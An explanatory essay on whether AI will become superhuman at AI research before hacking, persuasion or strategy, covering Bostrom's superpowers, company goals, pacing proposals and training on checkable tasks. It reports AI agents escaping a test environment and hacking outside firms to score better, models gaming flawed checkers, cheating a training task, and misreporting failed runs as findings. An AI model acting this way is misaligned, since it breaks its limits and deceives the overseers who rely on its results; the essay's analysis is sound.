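# Will AI become superhuman at AI research before it gains other capabilities that confer power?

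## What does it mean for AI research skill to come first?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to automate AI research, the work of designing, building and testing AI systems. If they succeed early, an AI could be better than any human at improving AI while people are still better at other things that bring power, such as breaking into computer networks, winning over voters or inventing weapons. Forecasters disagree about whether AI research skill will come first. The order affects how much warning people outside those companies would get and what they would have to defend first.

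The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that passage in *Superintelligence* (2014). Good's argument assumes a machine that already outdoes people at everything, including persuasion and war planning. The newer question is about a machine that is excellent at designing machines but still mediocre at much of the rest.

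### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom thought a single score for machine intelligence would be nearly useless, because nobody could tell from an IQ in the thousands what the machine could do. He listed six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and called outstanding skill at any of them a "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, describes all six. The examples below are invented.

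- Intelligence amplification, the skill of improving intelligence: an AI finds a training method that gets a much stronger AI out of the same chips.
- Strategizing: an AI works out how a rival government will respond to a trade ban, and prepares for the response before announcing the ban.
- Social manipulation: an AI talks a technician into connecting an isolated computer to the internet.
- Hacking: an AI finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software and moves money out through it.
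- Technology research: an AI designs a drone that existing air defences cannot stop.
- Economic productivity: an AI earns money by writing software for clients, then spends it on lobbyists.

All of these are power-relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that could give an AI, or whoever directs it, influence over the world.

Bostrom singled out skill at improving AI because an AI that has it can use it to gain the other superpowers. For example, an AI that is bad at conversation but very good at building AI can build a successor with social skills, or add those skills to itself. He expected that a self-improving AI might at first be much better at technical work than at social tasks, since skill at improving AI is presumably closely related to mathematics, programming and computer science. But he warned against assuming that it would stay that way. In his illustrative takeover story, the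 AI first becomes superhuman at improving itself and gains its other superpowers as a result.

Bostrom did not predict that AI research skill would arrive alone. He left open whether an AI could have some superpowers for any significant time while lacking the rest, since each might already require something like full general intelligence. He also didn't think an AI had to start with intelligence amplification. An AI that was brilliant at strategy could arrange for human programmers to do the research for it, and one that was brilliant at persuasion might do the same.

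Intelligence is also different from power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence would entail a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that the small increase in brain size and complexity that separates humans from other animals brought enormous power. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such power. Perhaps a supercomputer will be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not vastly more powerful. If Davis is right, even an AI that could make itself far more intelligent would need something else to gain great power.

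### What AI researchers do all day

"AI research" covers several jobs, and an AI could be very good at one and poor at another. A few terms help describe these jobs. Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program (the model) improves by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers to fit examples or feedback. This process is called training. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well.

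Suppose a researcher's idea is that models might learn mathematics faster if they see easy problems before hard ones. The researcher designs an experiment by deciding how large a model to use, what to compare it with and which benchmark to use. The engineering work is to write and debug the training code and put the problems in order of difficulty. Running the experiment may take one command, or it may require spreading the job over hundreds of machines and watching for failures overnight. The researcher then analyzes the results to find out whether any improvement is real or noise. Finally, the researcher decides whether to repeat the test on a bigger model, change the training recipe or drop the idea.

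*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, but counts coding as part of experiment design and groups choosing what to do next with generating ideas. It defines AI R&D automation as the use of AI for any part of this process, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Existing benchmarks, according to the paper, mostly test the software engineering part. There is less evidence about how well AI chooses ideas, though the paper cites one early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

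The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mainly distinguishes coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the two separately because they speed up research in different ways. Faster coding gets experiments ready sooner. But experiments use compute, and a company's supply is limited, so after a while extra coding speed just leaves more experiments waiting for chips. Better taste helps even when the number of experiments stays the same, because the company learns more from each one.

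### From automated coder to superintelligence

One of AI Futures Project's milestones is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have that preference and still find its engineers useful for some tasks, so the milestone does not require the AI to beat every engineer at every task.

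An older milestone, the superhuman coder, was more demanding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, written to accompany a well-known scenario from the same group, required it to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That definition also left out having ideas and setting priorities. *Timelines Forecast* guessed that the first such AI would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but did not make this a condition. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the superhuman coder as similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger, which matters when comparing dates from different years.

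The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that can fully automate AI software research, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's. Its test imagines placing the AI in a present-day AI company and letting it use 1% of the company's compute. The AI qualifies if research choices become as good as they would be if every researcher there were as skilled as the company's best one. It must also meet the standard for an automated coder, which allows 5% of compute. The term "superhuman" is slightly too strong, because the AI only has to match the best person on taste. The group calls an AI clearly beyond that person a superintelligent AI researcher, defined as one whose lead over the company's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one.

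A superhuman AI researcher need not be good at diplomacy, for example, whereas a superintelligence would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines a milestone between the two, an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually everything. The group's test is whether the AI could take over 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI-research-first hypothesis concerns the time between a superhuman AI researcher and this more general AI. It matters a great deal if that gap lasts years, but hardly at all if general ability arrives in the same week. The group's model converts research skill into general ability to date the later milestones, but the group calls that conversion very rough.

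### First in what sense?

People who say that AI research will come first may be making any of these claims:

- The skill claim: AI research is the first power-relevant capability at which AI passes the best humans.
- The power claim: AI research is the first at which AI reaches the level where the skill gives its holder real power.
- The effects claim: AI research is the first through which AI changes the wider world on a large scale.

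The claims sound alike, but one can be true when another is false. This invented example shows how three skills might develop, in years from some starting point.

| Skill | AI passes the best human | The skill confers power | Large effects on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Hacking | Year 4 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Economic productivity | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 1 |

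In year 1 the AI can do the work of an ordinary clerk for very little money. Firms everywhere use it for bookkeeping and translation, and many people lose their jobs. No firm gains much power from this, because its competitors use the same AI. By year 2 the AI is competent at hacking, though still worse than the best humans. Its owner can run ten thousand copies at once against hospitals and water companies with neglected security, which is enough to threaten a country, and in year 3 somebody uses it to do this. That same year the AI overtakes the best human AI researchers. Turning its discoveries into a far stronger model takes another year of experiments and training, and the public feels the consequences in year 5.

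So in the same history, AI research comes first on the skill claim, hacking on the power claim and office work on the effects claim. An AI company, a security agency and a labour economist could each give a different answer about which came first without getting any facts wrong.

The AI-research-first hypothesis is the skill claim. Much of the worry around it depends on the power claim, and support for one is not automatically support for the other. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) gives a good reason to distinguish them. Earlier writing had concentrated on a decisive strategic advantage, enough for an AI to dominate the world completely. Sotala argued that a lesser "major strategic advantage" could be enough for a catastrophe, and that certain "crucial capabilities" could become dangerous at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.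 AI can therefore reach a dangerous level of a skill while it is still worse at it than the best people, and how much worse will differ from skill to skill.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

"Superhuman" could mean better than a typical professional, the best individual or a whole organisation, and these standards can be far apart. Because AI can be copied, human experience is a poor guide to how far apart they are. Ten thousand mediocre AI hackers can each try a different way into a system, so together they may outdo an expert team even though none of them comes close to its best member. But when compute allows only fifty experiments a month, one excellent researcher may choose them better than ten thousand mediocre ones.

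Bostrom's own standard was higher than any of these. He counted an AI as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined, so he concluded that at most one agent at a time could have a given superpower. By that standard, a company could replace all its researchers with AI and still lack the intelligence amplification superpower, if the other AI companies and their AI together did more research. The threat from hacking and persuasion also depends on the defenders' abilities, so a fixed level of hacking skill becomes less of a threat once the defenders have good AI too.

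Comparisons between skills can easily mislead if they use a different human standard for each. If AI has to beat only the median researcher at AI research but the most persuasive living politician at persuasion, AI research will come first for almost any AI. Even the best human in each skill is an uneven standard. AI research at leading companies is a small, young profession, while almost everyone has tried to persuade somebody, so the best persuader comes from a much larger pool. Few comparisons are careful about this, but the AI Futures Project addressed a version of the problem when defining superintelligence. It imagined the same broad population, everyone who took the American college admission tests, receiving professional training in each task, and treated the median of that group as the typical professional.

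### Why the order matters

If AI becomes dangerous at hacking first, the signs are likely to be public. Banks would report thefts, software companies would issue urgent fixes, and governments would get a frightening but limited demonstration of the danger while AI was still weak in other ways. If AI research comes first, the decisive change would happen inside a few companies' data centres, and outsiders might see little more than faster product releases. Several other dangerous abilities could then follow quickly, depending on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and the public would have had less practice at dealing with dangerous AI.

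The defences differ as well. The most urgent defence against AI hackers is to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers do. The first line of defence against an AI that mainly excels at AI research is oversight of that research by people who understand what the AI is doing and can stop it. Chan and colleagues worry that this oversight could weaken just as the need for it grows, since companies may keep fewer human researchers while the volume of AI work to check goes up. They also think AI agents are easier to oversee in some ways, because they leave detailed logs and nobody objects to monitoring them around the clock. They want companies to track things like how researchers spend their time, what permissions AI systems have and how often those systems subvert the controls on them.

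Chan and colleagues also point out that faster AI research would not speed up everything equally. If AI learned to forecast attacks before it learned to help people make biological weapons, defenders would be better prepared at each level of danger, and the acceleration could do good on balance. Safety research may instead fall behind, because progress in it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Institutions already take years to learn what a new technology does and agree on a response, although a sudden acceleration might shock governments into moving faster.

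## Are AI developers aiming at AI research first?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want AI to do more of the work of building AI, and all three say it has already sped them up. OpenAI has gone furthest in public by setting dates for this goal. This is some reason to expect AI research skill to come first, but companies can miss or change their goals.

### What the companies have said

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, 2025). According to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), MIT Technology Review later reported that OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation on this project.

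OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. By "research intern" it meant an AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is plausible by that definition, but the published evidence is thin. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That may be normal for an intern, but *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* had described the promise as an AI that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries, and it is less clear that OpenAI has achieved that.

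The second goal, which OpenAI now dates to March 2028, is much harder. Kahn explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the automated researcher would set its own research questions and need less supervision. That takes research taste, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's AI agents write. OpenAI also admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors with little or no human help.

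*When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's June statement on the same subject, gave no date but described three possible futures: progress could stall, AI could do most of the work of AI development while people choose the direction, or AI could build its successors by itself. Anthropic thought the second most likely on current evidence. It said Claude, its AI, still lagged well behind people at choosing goals, but argued that this may matter less than it seems. It reasoned that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an AI with mediocre judgement about what to pursue could still speed up research a great deal. Anthropic also acknowledged that more compute and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

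Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", according to Chan and colleagues. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google's work on Gemini, said recursive self-improvement was a major reason for the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI this way, but neither calls it full recursive self-improvement.

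Investors are also funding self-improving AI. Recursive, a start-up that focuses on it, raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026).

Chinese developers' aims are less clear. They are close enough behind American companies for their choices to matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, as Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). But a company can keep up by building good general models or copying published methods, so being close behind is weak evidence that it has made automated research a priority.

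### Why start with their own work?

One reason is that the same product serves customers and researchers. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity automate software engineering, which is a large part of AI research, and they have a big market. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, so a customer whose engineers used as much would pay OpenAI over $100,000 a year for each of them.

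AI companies also employ people who can judge how good an AI is at AI research. When Claude makes a mistake in training code, an Anthropic engineer may notice within minutes and take over. Anthropic tracks how often its staff correct or redirect Claude, and can see which kinds of work still go wrong. A company trying to build a superhuman diplomat would employ few diplomats, and might wait years to learn whether the AI's advice had been good.

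Competition gives developers another incentive to automate AI research. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months behind its rival and AI lets it work one and a half times as fast, it can do nine months' worth of research in six months and catch up. But the rival has the same incentive, so both may speed up and the gap may stay the same.

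The companies also give more altruistic reasons. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it responds to powerful AI by building more powerful AI. The argument could still be correct if rivals will build dangerous systems anyway. But it supports building AI for defence, and making AI good at AI research is only an indirect way to do that.

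### Products or research?

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the AI 2027 timelines forecast, doubted that most developers were trying to automate research. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), it judged that since April 2025 only Anthropic had put heavy effort into using coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumers, with the video app Sora and shopping features, and seemed to have built Codex to compete with Claude Code. Google DeepMind had changed little, still emphasising fundamental research and investing heavily in its developers' productivity, as it always had. Elon Musk's xAI was working on the algorithm for the social network X and on "sexy companions", and its coding was probably too weak to help its research at all.

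FutureSearch was testing whether at least one leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, which it thought the AI 2027 scenario required. A company with a popular product has good reasons not to do that, because chips running research agents can't serve paying customers at the same time.

The verdict on OpenAI now looks outdated. Besides reportedly refocusing its research, the company now scores its models on an internal index of skill at AI research, with tasks such as debugging research systems and improving another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the share of OpenAI's compute used to run coding agents for its own staff grew by a factor of 100 in six months. That share may have started near zero, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI devotes most of its resources to internal AI. But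 it does show that OpenAI is trying hard to automate its research, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that Google has moved in the same direction.

Products and research also conflict less than FutureSearch suggested. A consumer video app does little for AI research, but better coding agents help with both products and research, and their sales pay for more chips. Commercial pressure could therefore push companies towards automating research, as long as customers keep wanting AI with the skills that researchers need.

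### How much does effort decide?

Companies can try hard to teach an AI a skill and still fail, and research taste is the obvious skill where this could happen. Suppose OpenAI wants to teach an AI to choose which ideas deserve a large training run. Each large run takes weeks and a lot of expensive compute, so the AI would get few chances to learn from its choices, however many staff worked on the project.

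Skills that nobody prioritized can also arrive early. Anthropic lists several things that AI was once bad at and later became good at, such as explaining why a joke is funny and working out what other people believe. Hacking is a more worrying example. OpenAI's public target was an automated researcher by 2028, yet by September 2026 Pachocki was writing that AI models already had superhuman abilities at breaking into and out of computer systems. Some of this ability probably came from work on coding, so effort aimed at AI research can produce a different dangerous skill first.

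Anthropic also reports that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. If this held for all skills, extra effort on AI research would matter less than it appears to. But the measurements Anthropic describes mostly concern coding and research, including "squishier" capabilities like code quality, so they are weak evidence about whether persuasion or military strategy is keeping pace.

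The companies are putting money, staff and compute into automating AI research, which gives it an advantage, perhaps a large one, over other capabilities. This doesn't guarantee that AI will become superhuman at AI research first.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also decide to hold AI research back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This lasted two weeks, though other research continued.

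In August OpenAI restricted work on one model, Astra, after early signs that it had critical hacking abilities. According to the company's figures, the computing power that Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% the following week, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers only the most dangerous model may therefore do little to reduce the total amount of AI research.

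Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In September the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, in a letter to them that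 the New York State Assembly published (2026).

In June, Anthropic had described why pausing is difficult. If one company stops, another takes the lead. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheats might win the race. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it.

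Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Another rule would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

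The most relevant proposal is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks from 30 September. If the first had counted as significantly more capable, and the wait had started at its release, Google could not have used it to improve any of the other three. The company could still have used its older models, so the effect of waiting depends on how much better the new one is at research.

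Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

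*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking why the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to let a government decide, which Amodei's November plan partly does. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with the September essay, although Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This worry applies less strongly to a slowdown, since a lead of six to twelve months leaves some room for a delay of two or three months.

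A waiting period would not by itself change which skill comes first. A model that is superhuman at AI research would already have that skill when the wait began, and the delay would also slow the arrival of later models that are superhuman at hacking or persuasion. To change the order, developers would have to train models for different skills, for example by moving their best people from AI research tasks to medicine. OpenAI's shift of compute and Anthropic's shift of staff suggest they could do this within weeks or months. Some safety measures may favour AI research. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. For now, outside businesses can make little use of a new model, but after 14 days Anthropic's researchers can use it to help build the next one.

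## Why would checkable results favour coding and machine learning?

A company can only train an AI at a skill if it has a way to tell good work from bad. For much of coding and machine learning, a program can do this in seconds, whereas nobody can write a program to check whether a peace treaty will last. A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually with a program. If AI improves fastest at verifiable tasks, it could become superhuman at AI research while still mediocre at politics. But some other skills, including hacking, are at least as easy to check.

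### How models learn from automatic checks

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as a repeated loop of four steps. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program scores the answers. It runs each function on fifty pairs of dates, and awards 1 point if every result is right and 0 otherwise.
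3. The training software compares each score with the group's average. If two functions pass, the average is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the two successes more likely and answers like the six failures less likely.

Then the loop moves on to another problem. Nobody has to write an example solution or explain what went wrong, so a company with enough problems and chips can run the loop millions of times.

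If all eight functions fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens approaches the model already finds occasionally, but can't reliably create ones it never finds. So training requires both a checker and a task easy enough for the model to succeed now and then.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Diets are the other way round: anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for people. Wei's law favours tasks that meet five conditions:

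- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument and adds that the AI needs an environment it can reset. For example, an AI can replay the same chess position a million times, which it can't do with a real election.

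Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This is weaker than it sounds, because researchers rarely build benchmarks they can't score, so we couldn't tell from benchmarks if AI had also become excellent at something uncheckable. But the explanation behind the law is convincing, because a model gets far more practice when each attempt takes seconds to score.

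People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, and AI companies' own engineers can do this for software.

### What if the checker makes mistakes?

Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. With a perfect checker, the company can discard the failures and keep a working solution, so it can solve the problem almost every time by running the model 500 times.

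Now suppose the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers. On average, the 500 attempts contain 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones. The checker passes all 5 right answers and about 5 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that repeated attempts face this kind of limit in any field where the checker sometimes passes wrong answers. On a harder problem, where the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the same checker passes about ten wrong answers for every right one.

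Training is more forgiving. According to Rad and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on a number called J:

J = 1 − (share of right answers that fail) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

In the example J is 0.99, so the model would still learn well. As long as J is above zero, right answers pass more often than wrong ones, and random mistakes by the checker mostly slow the model down. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the scores on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all the scores were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Coding can tolerate errors too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained with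 30% errors in both directions reached a peak test score of 0.869, compared with 0.892 with 5% errors, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit are much more dangerous. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the checker wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger the mistake and got 0.6% of answers right instead of 86%. Another model was trained against an AI judge that approved of phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning. Eventually 94% of its answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

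Ordinary software tests have similar gaps. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that these tests are less thorough than programs that check mathematical proofs, since a test only covers the cases its author thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that still passed the tests. Training on those tasks could teach a model to write convincing but broken code.

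### Which parts of AI research can a program check?

Programs can check much of the engineering in AI research. They can test whether code works. They can also time a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, and confirm that a faster version gives the same results. Programs can also measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Once two models are trained, comparing their losses makes it easy to rank the methods used to train them.

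But training those models takes time and money. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, give the example of a small model that takes about 45 hours to train on one Nvidia B200 chip. At their prices, checking one idea costs about $640. Reinforcement learning might require checking 25,600 ideas, which would cost over $16 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but not the same number of experiments on models anywhere near the size of its best ones.

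Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned a model's research ideas into code and ran the experiments, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a setup of this kind in which testing one batch of ideas occupied 1,024 chips at once. When Si and colleagues used the results for reinforcement learning, the average idea got better but the best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. This is a problem because one excellent research idea is usually worth more than a hundred decent ones.

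They had more success with a search method that kept the best ideas and asked for variations on them. It cut the time needed to train a small model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. On a second task, improving a model's training in mathematics, it slightly beat the best student in a Stanford course. Those experiments used AI from 2025, so current models would probably do better. The researchers also had to guard against cheating. During early development, the AI several times changed the small model in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, which made the model useless despite its excellent score.

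It's much harder to check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. A new design might make small models slightly worse but make a model a thousand times larger much better. Every experiment on small models would count against it. The company would have to risk a large training run to find out, and might still not know whether the new design or some other change caused the result.

A program can confirm that an experiment ran, but noticing that it measured the wrong thing takes judgement, even when the experiment is small. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra gave the models too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

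### Can companies train AI without clean checks?

To try to avoid most of the cost of real experiments, Lin and colleagues had an AI predict the results. They gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 experiments and asked it to estimate how much each new idea would help. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose ideas that got high estimates.

The smaller model may learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates. This happened when the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout training. Its accuracy at picking the better of two ideas fell from 72% at the start to 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. In one case it predicted that a change would help when it actually did harm, and the smaller model proposed that change more and more often.

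To prevent this, Lin and colleagues periodically tested the predictor's highest-rated ideas in real experiments and added the results to its records. The predictor then stayed right at least 61% of the time. After 200 real experiments and about $56,000 in total costs, the smaller model's ideas brought more than twice the average improvement of GPT-6 Sol's. This suggests that companies can train a simple form of research taste without running a real experiment to check every idea. However, all the experiments used fairly small models, so an idea that works only at large scale could still get a bad score.

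Records of old experiments may also help in new areas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 experimental records, which had taken more than 171,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) to produce. Giving a predictor lessons from other kinds of experiment raised the best improvement it found by 11.6%. If this holds more widely, leading AI companies have an advantage in training research taste because they have years of private records.

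There may be no experiment that can test an essay or a piece of advice. A company can instead use an AI judge with a list of criteria, or train a model to do the checking, as in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). Gupta and Joshi found that such judges tend to pass answers they should reject. One passed about a third of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark, and some approved a response that was just a colon. In another study, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking got stronger. If the same happens with persuasion or strategy, the feedback could become unreliable just as the AI approaches the level of the best humans.

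### How do the six superpowers compare?

The table applies Wei's conditions to Bostrom's six superpowers. The entries are rough judgements, and each superpower includes some tasks that are easy to check and others that are not.

| Superpower | Speed of feedback | Cost of feedback | Reliability of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Seconds for code, hours or days for a small training run, weeks for a large one | Almost nothing for code, hundreds of dollars for a small run, far more for a large one | High for code and loss, low for whether an idea will work at a larger scale |
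| Hacking | Seconds to hours | Low on a practice network | High for breaking in, lower for escaping the notice of real defenders |
| Technology research | Seconds in a simulation, months or years with physical prototypes | Low in a simulation, high in a laboratory | High for physical tests, but simulations can be wrong |
| Economic productivity | Minutes for an office task, years for a new business | Low for office tasks, high for running a company | High for tasks with a right answer, lower for profits, which depend partly on luck |
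| Social manipulation | Minutes for a conversation, months for a lasting change of mind | Low with simulated people, higher with real ones | Low, since people misreport their views and simulated people may react differently |
| Strategizing | Minutes in a game, years in politics or war | Low in a game, very high in real life | High in a game, low in real life, where good plans can fail and bad ones succeed |

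Hacking has the best feedback. An AI can practise on an exact copy of the real software, and it either gets a secret file or doesn't. Feedback is nearly as good for the engineering side of AI research, but it is slow and expensive for deciding what to work on. Strategizing has the worst feedback, because nobody can replay a war five hundred times to see which plan works best. Persuasion is less clear, because a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could learn a lot from their reactions if it were willing to experiment on them.

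### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is even easier to check than hacking. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a program then checks every step. If AI becomes superhuman first at the tasks that are easiest to check, it should become superhuman at mathematics before AI research.

That does seem to be happening. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery, but that the effect was hard to measure. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They very roughly estimate that each result typically cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and 14 others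 needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) concludes that AI is now superhuman at solving open problems.

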